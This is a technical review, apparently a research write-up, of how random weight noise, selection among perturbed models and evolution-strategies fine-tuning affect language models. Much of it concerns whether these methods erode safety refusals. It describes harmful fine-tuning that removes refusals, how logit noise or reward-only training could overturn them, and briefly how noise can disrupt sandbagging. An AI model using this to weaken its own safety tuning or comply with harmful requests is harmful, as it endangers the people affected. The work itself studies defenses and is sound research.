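These results don't establish that noise training protects refusals from fine-tuning. GPT-2 had no safety tuning, and Liu and colleagues didn't fine-tune their refined models on harmful data. Qwen2.5-7B tolerates a great deal of noise without special training, yet brief harmful fine-tuning still removed its refusals. A direct test would train two models on the same safety examples, adding noise to the weights of only one during training, and then fine-tune both on the same harmful data.

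Some defenses train against a simulated attack instead of random noise. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* by Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) tests two of them on Llama-2-7B. Vaccine shifts the outputs of the attention layers in the direction that most raises the safety loss and trains the model to refuse anyway. Booster simulates a harmful training step and penalizes weights that would let that step make rapid progress.

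All the defended models refused ten out of ten harmful requests before the attack. After fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples, the Booster model refused five, the Vaccine model refused three, and the model trained with both methods refused two. A second run of the combined method produced four refusals, so the ranking could easily be chance. Akram and colleagues didn't attack an undefended model, so they didn't measure how much either defense helped. But even training against directed changes didn't prevent a large loss of refusals.

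## What happens when the best of many random perturbations is kept?

Keeping the best of many random perturbations can improve a model on the task used for selection, though usually by much less than the gain measured during selection. Combining the answers of dozens of the best perturbed models by vote gives larger gains, and random changes to a frozen model's output scores work about as well. The effect on refusals is uncertain, because a perturbation selected for its arithmetic score is no longer a typical random one.

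### How often noise helps

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how many random perturbations improve a language model. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

where s is the model's score on a task, ε is isotropic noise with σ = 0.001, and m is the required improvement. If m is five percentage points, δ is the share of perturbations that raise accuracy by at least that much. Noise this small is well inside the safety basin.

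The density rose with model size across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On GSM8K, the share of 500 perturbed models that matched or beat the original rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, it rose from 8% to 60%. Fisher's geometric model, a 1930 account of adaptation by random mutation, predicts the opposite trend as dimensions are added.

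Shares of 60% or 64% are weaker evidence of improvement than they seem. The models sampled their answers at random in these tests, so scores would vary even without weight noise. If the noise had no effect, about half the copies would still match or beat an accurately measured original. The 0% for the smallest model is far below half, so the clearest finding is that this amount of noise stops doing harm as models grow. The density of larger improvements, such as five points, also rose with model size, which is better evidence of real gains, although luck contributes there too.

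Varied pretraining seems to matter as well as size. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves and then made 1,000 randomly perturbed copies of it. After training on a mixture of curve types, the copies continued a straight line in many different ways, some of them correct. Perturbing an untrained network produced no good continuations, and after training on straight lines alone there was nothing left for perturbation to improve.

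### Are the improved models specialists?

To see whether the same perturbations help on every task, Gan and Isola tested 500 of them on seven. Four were mathematical: Countdown, GSM8K, MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. The others were short Python programs (MBPP), putting shuffled story sentences in order (ROCStories) and classifying chemical reactions (USPTO). They ranked the perturbed models on each task and calculated

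D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings for two tasks)

D is 0 when the models rank the same on every task, 1 when the rankings are unrelated, and above 1 when success on one task tends to go with failure on another. D increased with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the improved models are specialists that gain on one task and lose on others.

A rise in D suggests that a perturbation's rank on one task becomes a poorer guide to its rank on another in larger models, but it doesn't prove such a trade-off. Noise damages small models in general, which lowers their scores on every task together and keeps D low. As that damage fades in larger models, D would rise even if no perturbation made a model a specialist. Random variation in the scores also pushes D toward 1.

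### Guess, select and vote

Gan and Isola turned these observations into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Draw N random perturbations, with σ set to 0.001, 0.002 or 0.003.
2. Score each perturbed model on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the K models with the highest scores.
4. Give each new question to all K models and return their most common answer.

With N = 5,000 and K = 50, the search generates a million solutions but computes no gradients. The table shows accuracy for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct when each method used the same amount of training compute. GRPO and plain ES answer each question once, while the methods in the last two columns use 50 votes.

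| Task | Original | GRPO | ES | RandOpt | ES with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 10.0% | 32.6% | 55.6% | 58.4% | 61.9% |
| GSM8K | 79.8% | 83.2% | 85.8% | 87.1% | 87.9% |
| MATH-500 | 58.6% | 64.6% | 61.9% | 68.7% | 67.7% |
| OlympiadBench | 24.5% | 29.0% | 36.4% | 39.2% | 39.7% |
| MBPP | 69.5% | 77.0% | 77.2% | 75.9% | 76.3% |
| ROCStories | 54.7% | 56.3% | 64.5% | 56.5% | 55.0% |
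| USPTO | 38.5% | 49.7% | 52.9% | 42.3% | 39.8% |

RandOpt beats plain ES on the four mathematical tasks and loses on the other three. When ES also uses voting, it beats RandOpt on four of the seven.

Voting accounts for most of RandOpt's gain. In *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (Zhang, Yang and Kasneci, 2026), the original models averaged 41.9% across 25 combinations of model and task, the single best perturbation averaged 43.5%, and the 50-model vote averaged 56.3%.

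Part of the gain also comes from better formatting. On GSM8K, a strict checker rejects a correct number if the model doesn't put it after the required marker. Gan and Isola found that RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-3B to 86.7% under this check. Of the test questions, 19.0% became correct only because the format improved and 12.3% because the answer itself did, while 0.7% became wrong. So about three-fifths of the newly correct answers only needed the right format. The original model therefore scored about 56% under this check, far below the 79.8% in the table, presumably because the table uses more lenient grading.

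Noise can also raise scores by disrupting sandbagging, but Gan and Isola doubt that this explains their results. RandOpt raised the base version of OLMo3-7B from 31.3% to 59.3% on MATH-500, and that model's public training data and methods include no deliberate sandbagging.

### Similar gains from a frozen model

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced RandOpt's gains and asked whether they depend on changing the weights. Perturbing only one component of the first layer of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct recovered at least 85% of the gain on Countdown.

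They then left every weight alone. A language model gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and here picks the token with the highest one. Dufour and colleagues drew a random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's logit:

logits′ = logits + σε

Each draw of ε defines one ensemble member, which keeps the same token preferences for every word and every question. Selection depends on this consistency because, if the random numbers changed with each question, a high score on the 200 training questions would not help predict scores on new ones.

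In a matched comparison using Gan and Isola's code, the two methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task. Perturbing the logits was significantly better on three of the rest and significantly worse on the other three. The table gives accuracy on Countdown. In plain voting, the unperturbed model answers 50 times with ordinary random sampling, without any selection.

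| Model | Original | Plain voting | Weight noise | Logit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.3% | 7.2% | 12.6% | 12.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 12.5% | 24.9% | 33.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.7% | 56.1% | 53.5% | 57.1% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 66.6% | 92.0% | 91.8% | 91.6% |

Selection helps the two weakest models, whose ordinary samples are wrong too often for voting to correct. The two stronger models do about as well with plain voting. Gan and Isola reported only 12.8% for plain voting with the 3B model, which made RandOpt look much more distinctive. The sampling temperature may explain the difference, since Dufour and colleagues found that weaker models are very sensitive to it.

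They also explain that such different perturbations have similar effects because, to a first approximation, small weight noise shifts the logits in proportion to the noise. At σ = 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which noise changed OLMo's top-ranked token. The figure fell to 75.9% at σ = 0.002 and 25.3% at σ = 0.006.

These experiments show that reported gains of this size don't require a thicket of experts in weight space, but they don't rule one out. The language models tested had at most 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola measured their highest densities in a model with 32 billion.

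### Why the winner looks better than it is

The copy that scores highest among many perturbed models is usually both better than average and lucky. Suppose the original model's accuracy is 60%, and the true accuracies of its perturbed copies average 60% with a standard deviation of 2 points. Testing each copy on 200 questions adds sampling error with a standard deviation of √(0.6 × 0.4/200), or about 3.5 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(2² + 3.5²), or about 4 points. True differences account for only a quarter of the variance in those scores, so on average only a quarter of the winner's lead over 60% reflects higher true accuracy.

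| Perturbations tried | Winner's apparent gain | Winner's real gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 6.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 13.0 | 3.2 |
| 5,000 | 14.7 | 3.7 |

Going from 1,000 to 5,000 candidates adds half a point of real accuracy. In practice, the perturbed models answer the same 200 questions, often in the same way, so their scores probably differ less by luck than in this example.

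Measured results follow the same pattern. The best single perturbation that Dufour and colleagues found for OLMo-3-7B on Countdown gained 11 points on the questions used to select it and 2.4 on new ones. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) kept the best of 1,000 perturbations of Qwen2.5-1.5B. On MATH-500, that perturbation scored 5.3 points above the original model on the selection questions but 1.2 points below it on the test, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On GSM8K, it gained 7.3 points on the selection questions and 4.6 on the test.

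A more efficient search can make the problem worse. Cendra and colleagues also used Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to decide which perturbation to try next. In one GSM8K run, scores on the selection questions rose from about 80% to 88%, while test accuracy stayed near 68%. Using 1,000 selection questions instead of 200 gave better models.

The choice of selection rule can change which kind of search looks best. Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* compares ordinary perturbations with ones confined to a few directions. On four sets of Countdown problems, the confined search did better on two and worse on the other two.

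### Do the winners have anything in common?

Dufour and colleagues found that the 50 best perturbations for OLMo on Countdown were as close to perpendicular to one another as random pairs are. If selection finds real experts, one might expect the selected perturbations to point in similar directions.

But that test couldn't have detected a shared direction. Suppose the task score depends on movement along one direction. Even if the scores had no noise, the best 50 of 5,000 perturbations would move an average of only about 2.7σ along it, while each would have a total length of about σ√d. The expected cosine between two of these 50 would be about 2.7²/d, or one billionth for 7 billion weights. The cosine between two unrelated perturbations is typically about ten thousand times larger in magnitude.

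Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for structure in groups of the best perturbations. They split the top 50 into random halves and compared each half's main directions of variation, using a compressed version of the weights. These directions overlapped more than random subspaces would in all 25 combinations of model and task, but the halves' average directions agreed reliably in only 10. Selection may not be the only source of the overlap, because Gan and Isola's code reuses the same noise for weight matrices of the same shape, which could create some shared structure on its own.

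Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer another explanation of why some winners stay better on new questions. They found that adding a vector to the activations at each layer, the same for every input, improves a model about as much as ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA. Similar shifts in a region around each one also work. In their account, random weight noise produces an expert when it pushes the model into one of these regions, so wider regions should yield more experts.

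They repeated the search on GSM8K with 300 perturbations per model and retested the best 20 on new questions. The search found experts in 12 of 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested perturbations still beat the original model.

The search also covered nine other behaviors, such as answering in a particular language or copying the input. Among models where it found at least one expert, it succeeded for none of the behaviors in the narrowest quarter of regions and 17% of those in the widest quarter. Width and success were moderately correlated (0.43), so width is only part of the explanation.

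This account is compatible with the frozen-model result, because a fixed change to the logits is also a constant shift that applies to every input, though it occurs at the last step of the network.

### What selection could do to refusals

Gan and Isola's seven tasks don't test safety, and neither do the nine behaviors that Gröger and colleagues searched for. A brief literature search found no measurements of refusals in models with perturbations selected for another task, though some may exist.

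Small random noise strengthens a refusal about as often as it weakens it, but selecting perturbations for task performance can make one outcome more likely than the other. Evidence from unselected noise therefore doesn't settle what happens after selection. If r is the correlation between a perturbation's effect on the task and its effect on a refusal's margin, choosing a perturbation whose true task effect is k standard deviations above average shifts the margin by rk standard deviations on average.

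In the example above, the best of 5,000 perturbations had a real gain of 3.7 points, or about 1.8 standard deviations. Random noise overturns a refusal 2.3% of the time if the refusal's margin is 2 standard deviations of the noise's effect. A perturbation selected for the task would overturn the same refusal about 7% of the time if r were −0.3, and about 0.5% of the time if r were +0.3. If r were zero, selection would not change the 2.3% rate.

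Keeping the perturbation with the best task score could either protect or weaken safety tuning. General damage tends to lower both task scores and refusals, so discarding the worst performers could protect safety, especially at larger noise scales. But many GSM8K gains come from following format instructions more closely, and a perturbation that makes a model more obedient might also make it more willing to carry out harmful requests. In Springer and colleagues' experiments, arithmetic training made Qwen3-1.7B more harmful, so the weight directions that help with arithmetic probably affect refusals in some models.

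A single round of selection can't move a model far in the direction that selection favors. The best of 5,000 perturbations moves at most about 3.7σ in that direction, on average. At σ = 0.003, that is 0.011, compared with the 0.07 that Qwen2.5-7B's weights moved during brief training on harmful examples. A million candidates would raise the limit only to about 0.015. Repeating the selection from each new starting point can move the model further, because the small shifts can add up.

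Logit noise could affect refusals more directly, since many of them open with the same few words. Dufour and colleagues used a noise scale of 2 for OLMo in their main experiments. Noise of that size would put a compliant first token ahead of a refusing one in about 0.7% of draws if the refusing token led by 7 logits, and in 24% if it led by 2. Each draw applies to every request, so a draw that prevents one refusal would tend to prevent others that begin the same way.

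Whether refusals survive also depends on how developers deploy the selected models. A vote among 50 models could preserve a refusal that a few of them had lost, but voting needs short answers that match exactly, and replies to harmful requests are usually free text. Gan and Isola avoid voting by fine-tuning a single model on the ensemble's answers, and their fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B scored 84.3% on GSM8K. This is ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by itself.

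Zhang and colleagues instead combine the best perturbations into a single weight change, which averaged 50.0% across their 25 tests. They accept a change only if it helps on separate questions from the same task, and suggest that this check could also cover unrelated abilities. Adding harmful requests to the check would catch a loss of refusals before deployment.

A direct test would be easy to run, because researchers can recreate any perturbation from its random seed and noise scale. They could send the same harmful and harmless requests to the original model, to 50 selected perturbations and to 50 unselected ones with the same noise scales. The unselected group would show how noise affects refusals, and the difference between the selected and unselected groups would show the added effect of selection.

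## What does fine-tuning by evolution strategies do to safety tuning?

The effect of evolution strategies (ES) on refusals is still largely unknown. ES training moves a model's weights much farther than gradient training does, but nearly all of that movement is random, and random movement of this size usually does limited damage. The small part that follows the reward could affect refusals more than the rest. A brief search found no study that measured refusals after ES training on a task whose reward ignores safety, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from other abilities that the reward ignores, which sometimes decline, and from an experiment that included safety in the reward.

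### One iteration

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used ES to fine-tune all the weights of models with billions of them. One iteration works as follows:

1. Draw N = 30 random seeds. Each seed stands for a perturbation ε, isotropic noise with a standard deviation of 1, which a random number generator can recreate at any time.
2. Add σε to the current model, called the parent, to produce an offspring.
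3. Have the offspring answer the training questions, always choosing the likeliest token, and record its average reward R. Then subtract the same noise to restore the parent, and repeat with the next seed.
4. Standardize the 30 rewards: Zᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
5. Recreate each perturbation from its seed and update the parent:

θ ← θ + η · (1/N) · Σ Zᵢεᵢ

Papers on ES usually write the step size η as α.

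The method computes no gradients and stores only seeds, so it needs little more memory than running the model. Its population is surprisingly small, given that earlier versions used 10,000 or more offspring for models with at most a few million weights.

Experiments comparing ES with GRPO have produced different results. Qiu and colleagues used ES to raise Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on Countdown from 0.7% to 37.3%, while GRPO reached at most 14.8%. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the same model on the same task and got 53.0% with ES and 56.4% with GRPO. They suggest differences in GRPO code, settings or grading could explain the discrepancy.

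### Signal and drift

Suppose the reward rises steadily in one direction, the unit vector ĝ, and stays constant in every direction perpendicular to it. Each perturbation then splits into two parts:

εᵢ = uᵢĝ + εᵢ⊥

where uᵢ is a standard normal number and εᵢ⊥ is about √d long. Only uᵢ affects the reward, so Zᵢ is approximately uᵢ. Along ĝ, the update moves the model by

η · (1/N) · Σ uᵢ² ≈ η

because the square of a standard normal number averages 1. The rest of the update is η · (1/N) · Σ uᵢεᵢ⊥. Its N terms point in unrelated directions, so their squared lengths add up to about Nd. The length of the sum is therefore √(Nd), and multiplying by η/N gives

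η√(d/N)

Each step thus moves the model a distance η in the useful direction and η√(d/N) in directions that don't affect the reward. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that for a model with d = 7 billion weights and a population of N = 30, this drift is about 15,000 times as long as the useful movement. A larger population shortens the drift but leaves the useful movement unchanged.

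The signal is usually smaller than η, because real rewards jump around irregularly as the weights change. If those jumps have a standard deviation of s and the reward's slope is ‖g‖, the signal becomes

ησ‖g‖ / √(σ²‖g‖² + s²)

A larger noise scale σ makes the real differences between offspring stand out against the jumps.

Successive drifts add up like the steps of a random walk, so after T steps the squared distance from the starting weights is about

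η²Td/N

With Hoy and colleagues' settings of η = 0.00075 and N = 30, and with d = 4 billion, this gives the distance of about 87 calculated earlier for T = 100. They trained one model on four tasks in turn, for 100 steps each. The formula fits the whole run without any fitted constants:

| After training on | Predicted distance | ES, measured | GRPO, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
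| Mathematics | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| BoolQ (reading comprehension) | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

Over the first 100 steps, the signal can add up to at most 0.075 (100 × 0.00075). In a separate run of the same length, ES raised Countdown accuracy from 20.5% to 75.1%, so less than a thousandth of the distance it covered was enough to learn the task.

### How a model improves when every offspring is worse

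Dailey and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown and on small Sudoku puzzles, with σ = 0.001 and η = 0.0005. Partway through training, almost every offspring scored below its parent, yet the parent kept improving. At that point, a one-round search for the best perturbation would have found nothing useful. They saw the same pattern in OLMo 2 7B and in an image classifier with only 60,000 weights.

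All the perturbations have nearly the same length, so curvature lowers every offspring's reward by about the same amount, σ²Tr(Q)/2, where the matrix Q describes how fast the reward falls off around the parent. Standardizing subtracts the average reward, which cancels this shared loss and leaves the difference between offspring that moved in good directions and those that moved in bad ones.

The parent avoids most of the loss because the averaged update is much shorter than a perturbation. The parent's loss from curvature is η²Tr(Q)/(2N), which is 1/120 of each offspring's loss when η = σ/2 and N = 30.

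For example, suppose that moving a distance σ in the best direction raises the reward by 1 point, and that curvature lowers each offspring's reward by 6 points. The best of 30 offspring moves about 2σ in that direction, so it scores 4 points below its parent. The update moves the parent σ/2 in the same direction, which gains 0.5 points and loses 0.05 to curvature. The parent improves by 0.45 points even though every offspring scored below it.

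The experiments support this account. Adding noise to the original model barely changed its average reward, but adding noise after 100 training steps consistently lowered it. After 500 steps, Sudoku offspring scored several standard deviations below their parent. Dailey and colleagues also tested 300 perturbations at several sizes. Those that did relatively well at large sizes tended to do well at small ones too, where some beat the parent. Training with a smaller σ produced more offspring that beat the parent, but the parent learned more slowly because irregular jumps in the reward hid the useful differences.

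Averaging also helps. Moving the parent toward only the best of the 30 offspring, by the length of a normal update, still improved it, but less than using the full weighted sum did.

### What the drift does to other abilities

If drift lowers the reward, later steps push the weights back. Nothing pushes them back if the drift affects only behavior that the reward doesn't measure. For that behavior, T steps of ES should act much like adding isotropic noise once, with a noise scale of

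η√(T/N)

because the total drift spreads evenly over all d weights. While the quadratic approximation holds, the expected KL divergence from the original model is then η²T·Tr(F)/(2N), which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

Hoy and colleagues tested this resemblance by moving a model's weights along the ES update, the GRPO update and random directions. Scores on tests outside the training tasks fell similarly along the ES and random directions. They fell faster along the GRPO direction over the same distance, but GRPO training stops after a far shorter distance.

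After training on all four tasks, ES had lowered the model's MMLU score from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, ES raised the score from 79.7% to 81.9%, and GRPO lowered it to 78.4%. Drift doesn't harm every ability equally, and training on one task can improve performance on another.

ES also changed the model's output probabilities more broadly than GRPO did. Training on mathematics shifted its chemistry answers by a median KL divergence of 0.31 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. Across three runs, the change on other tasks averaged 53% of the change on the trained task for ES and 23% for GRPO. The ES runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 41 percentage points.

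Drift may not account for all of this. Before any training on BoolQ, the KL divergence on its questions was 0.13 after 100 steps of ES, 0.36 after 200 and 0.55 after 300. If it had grown in proportion to the number of steps, it would have been 0.13, 0.27 and 0.40. Higher-order terms or the signal could explain the excess, but the runs differed enough that it could also be chance.

Abdi and colleagues found a larger loss. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 200 Countdown problems and tracked its accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text. Countdown accuracy was near its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10% below its peak. The GRPO model's HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable.

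The drift law predicts this for a run that continues after the task is learned. The training signal can no longer improve the model, but standardization still scales up the remaining differences between the offspring's scores to a standard deviation of 1. The updates therefore stay just as large, and the weights keep drifting.

Abdi and colleagues attribute the loss of an earlier ability to the size and density of the ES updates. After 500 steps, the ES model's weights had moved about a thousand times as far as the GRPO model's. ES had changed nearly all of the weights, while GRPO had left about 95% of them essentially unchanged. But the researchers tested only one earlier ability, after training on only one task.

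### Is the forgetting permanent?

Schweighofer, Hayes and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning with Evolution Strategies*, argue that the loss is a drift in performance that often reverses. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown, HellaSwag accuracy fell by 8 points over 300 steps, then returned to its original level by the end of training. When they trained on GSM8K or on ProofWriter, a set of logic problems, other abilities did not decline markedly on average.

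They also found that training on ProofWriter with GRPO considerably reduced other abilities, mostly GSM8K accuracy. Over a range of models and tasks, though, ES caused more forgetting, with a median change in other abilities of −2.5 points, compared with +0.3 for GRPO.

Accuracy doesn't reliably recover before training ends. Over three Countdown runs, HellaSwag accuracy ended an average of 8.2 points below where it started, with a standard deviation of 9.0. Even when the score recovers, the weights keep moving away from where they started. If an ability depends on a few steep directions, a random walk can drift back along those directions while moving farther away along the others.

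*Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* offers another explanation for the results of Abdi and colleagues, which is that the model overfitted its small training set. After ES training on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct improved by an average of 1.5 points on five other tasks. But Schweighofer and colleagues also used only 200 training examples and saw little forgetting on two of their three tasks, so a small training set can't be the whole explanation.

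The amount of drift may explain more of the disagreement. The table gives each run's drift as an equivalent noise scale, assuming a typical weight of 0.02 for the first row and a step size of 0.0005 for the last.

| Training run | Equivalent noise scale | Change in other abilities |
|---|---|---|
| *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0008 | Up 1.5 points on five tasks |
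| Hoy and colleagues, after one task | 0.0014 | MMLU down 0.5 points |
| Hoy and colleagues, after four tasks | 0.0027 | MMLU down 3.7 points |
| Abdi and colleagues, 500 steps | 0.0020 | HellaSwag down about 10% |

The models and tests differ, so these rows don't form a clean trend. Still, the run with the least drift showed no forgetting, and both runs with clear forgetting drifted at least twice as far per weight.

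Much of the drift may also be unnecessary. In the same study, resetting the smallest weight changes to zero left accuracy on the trained task broadly stable until only a small share of the changes remained. For Llama-3.2-3B, resetting the smallest 93% reduced the model's relative distance from its starting weights from 0.042 to 0.026. The study interprets this as a sign that a sparse subset of the changes accounts for the performance on the task. However, the largest 7% of changes in pure Gaussian noise would carry about 35% of the squared length, close to the 38% for this model, so the remaining changes needn't be special.

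### Anchoring the weights

If drift causes the forgetting, a larger population should reduce it. Schweighofer and colleagues confirmed this by training on Countdown and measuring the change in six other tasks. They also tested anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back toward their starting values θ₀ after every update:

θ ← θ − ηλ(θ − θ₀)

where λ sets the strength of the pull. A variant moves each weight back by a fixed amount instead of a fixed fraction. The table gives averages over three runs, with the standard deviation in parentheses.

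| Training | Gain on Countdown | Average change on other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| N = 30 | 45.3 points | −5.2 (4.7) |
| N = 128 | 48.6 | −0.6 (1.9) |
| N = 256 | 48.4 | +0.3 (1.8) |
| N = 30, anchored by a fraction | 43.8 | −1.0 (2.4) |
| N = 30, anchored by a fixed amount | 44.3 | −0.9 (0.6) |

The results for larger populations roughly match the quadratic approximation, in which damage is proportional to squared drift and therefore to 1/N. Given the loss of 5.2 points at N = 30, the approximation predicts losses of 1.2 points at N = 128 and 0.6 at N = 256. The measured losses were slightly smaller, but the differences were well within the variation between runs.

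Anchoring reduces the drift by a similar amount without requiring more offspring, and it added 1% to 2% to the running time. With η = 0.0005 and λ = 10, each update removes 0.5% of the distance to the starting weights. The drift stops growing when this pull balances the new noise, at the distance an unanchored run would drift in 1/(2ηλ) = 100 steps. Schweighofer and colleagues observed such a plateau at about the distance reached by an unanchored run with N = 128.

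Anchoring also limits movement in the useful direction to about 1/λ, which is 0.1 for λ = 10. This probably explains why very strong anchoring preserved the other abilities but reduced the gain on Countdown.

Even with anchoring, ES moved the weights more than ten times as far as GRPO did, but the KL divergence on other tasks was about the same for both. Distance alone therefore doesn't determine how much a model forgets. Schweighofer and colleagues tested only tasks with checkable answers. They did not test whether anchoring preserves safety, which they leave to future work.

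### What would ES do to refusals?

ES could weaken refusals through drift or through the signal. Experiments with random noise give an estimate of the effect of drift. At Dailey and colleagues' settings, 500 steps produce drift equivalent to noise with σ = 0.002. Noise of this size raised the attack success rate of HarmBench requests on Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 6 to 15 points, if the noise levels Liu and colleagues reported are in thousandths. Qwen2.5-7B stayed inside its safety basin up to about σ = 0.003. ES would reach that level after roughly 1,100 steps at Dailey and colleagues' settings, or 480 at Hoy and colleagues' larger step size. Drift from a typical run should therefore leave refusals of blunt requests mostly intact but overturn some borderline ones.

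The signal is far shorter, but it keeps pushing in a consistent direction. Let c be the cosine between the direction that raises the reward fastest and the direction that weakens a particular refusal fastest. If neither direction changes during training, the signal moves the model up to cηT toward losing that refusal. Drift typically moves it η√(T/N) toward or away from losing it. The signal therefore has the larger effect when

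|c| > 1/√(TN)

For 500 steps and a population of 30, the threshold is 0.008, which is a very slight overlap but far above the typical cosine between random directions in a model this size. In practice the threshold is higher, because the reward's steepest direction changes during training and the signal is usually smaller than η.

Over those 500 steps, the signal can move the weights by a total of 0.25. The brief harmful fine-tuning that removed Qwen2.5-7B's refusals moved its weights by only 0.07, so the signal is large enough to remove safety tuning if it points in a bad direction.

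Gradient fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can weaken safety tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that the attack success rates of LLaMA2-7B and Mistral-7B rose after fine-tuning on GSM8K, sentiment classification or code. ES might have the same effect with a reward for arithmetic. However, it rewards correct answers instead of training the model to imitate written ones, so it may change the weights in a different direction.

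"Self-evolving" models learn from problems or answers that they generate themselves, but gradients update their weights, so research on them doesn't show how evolution strategies or random drift affect safety tuning. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three such models for 500 steps with two methods, one of them based on GRPO. Refusal rates on AdvBench fell from 96–99% to about 70–75%. This is further evidence that training on a reward without a safety term can erode refusals.

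ES might also help attackers who send the same request many times. GRPO tends to narrow the range of a model's answers, while ES largely preserves it. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, the chance that Llama-3.2-3B answered a hard science question correctly at least once in 32 attempts rose from 90.4% to 95.5% after ES and fell to 88.4% after GRPO. If the same holds for harmful requests, an ES-trained model could be as likely as a GRPO-trained one to refuse a single attempt but more likely to comply at least once in 32 attempts.

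Training the same model on arithmetic with populations of 30 and 256 could separate the effects of drift and signal. The larger population divides the squared drift by 8.5 but leaves the signal unchanged. If refusals survive better with the larger population, drift was causing most of the damage. If they weaken equally in both runs, the arithmetic reward itself is making the model less likely to refuse, and only changing the reward or limiting the signal would help.

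### Putting safety into the reward

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) used ES to strengthen refusals directly. The team started with VibeThinker-3B, a small open model tuned for reasoning. It gave more unsafe responses than Qwen2.5-3B, their pre-tuning baseline.

With a safety reward, the signal in the ES update favors refusing harmful requests. Drift that weakens refusals lowers the reward, so later steps can correct it, but only for the kinds of request that appear in training.

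The training set had 15 harmful and 15 harmless requests. For harmful requests, a judge model graded how much help the response gave, with three-quarters of the weight on the final answer and one-quarter on the visible reasoning. For harmless requests, it rewarded helpfulness, so that refusing everything would score badly. A response without a final answer received no reward.

During training, a system prompt told the model to refuse harmful requests. This made safe responses more common, which gave ES more differences between offspring to learn from. The test omitted the prompt because people who download an open model may not use one. In the test, the model responded eight times to each of 200 new harmful requests. A judge model read both the reasoning and the answer in each response and marked the response unsafe if it gave substantial help with the request. MATH-200 is a set of 200 mathematics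 problems.

| Model | Unsafe responses | Change in points (95% interval) | MATH-200 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 15.4% | – | 93.0% |
| ES | 13.8% | −1.7 (−3.9 to +0.4) | 91.5% |
| ES with anchoring | 9.9% | −5.5 (−7.6 to −3.5) | 92.5% |
| GRPO | 15.2% | −0.2 (−1.9 to +1.6) | 88.0% |

Anchored ES cut the rate of unsafe responses by about a third, to slightly below Qwen2.5-3B's 10.5%, and the tuned model solved only one fewer mathematics problem than the original model. The rate fell on both sources of test requests, from 8.3% to 4.6% on AILuminate and from 22.6% to 15.3% on SORRY-Bench. ES with the same safety reward but no anchoring had no statistically significant effect.

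These results don't show that ES is better than GRPO at restoring safety. The GRPO run used 1,000 training requests and a different number of responses, and GRPO's ranking was unstable. In two further evaluations where the model always produced the most likely token, GRPO's unsafe rate was 3.0 points above the original model's in one and 5.5 points below it in the other.

The benefit of anchoring is also uncertain, because Latif and colleagues trained each model only once. Their intervals cover variation between test requests but not between training runs, and Schweighofer and colleagues found that ES runs can differ a great deal. With a step size of 0.0005, anchoring would have roughly halved the squared drift by step 150, when Latif and colleagues took the models they tested. The smaller drift could explain part of the 3.8-point gap between the two ES runs, but so could chance differences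 in their perturbations.

The same judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, graded both the training responses and the main test, so some of the improvement may reflect how that model grades. Latif and colleagues had also checked earlier exploratory models on the test requests, so the requests weren't entirely new. They haven't yet run a separate test for excessive refusal, such as XSTest, so the safer model may be refusing more harmless requests.

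## Where do simple models of adaptation go wrong about neural networks?

Simple models of adaptation mispredict neural networks mainly because they treat every dimension as equally important. Fisher's geometric model, the best known, implies that random changes to billions of weights should never improve a language model, yet evolution strategies (ES) learn from such changes. Most of this contradiction disappears if only a few directions matter. That correction doesn't explain why the edge of the safety basin is uneven, or what happens to refusals when the reward doesn't measure them.

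### Fisher's geometric model

R. A. Fisher described his geometric model of adaptation in 1930 (Tenaillon, 2014, *The Utility of Fisher's Geometric Model in Evolutionary Genetics*). In the model, an organism is a point in a space with n axes, one for each independent trait. One point is the optimum, and fitness falls with distance from it. A mutation moves the organism a distance r in a random direction, and it helps if it brings the organism closer to the optimum.

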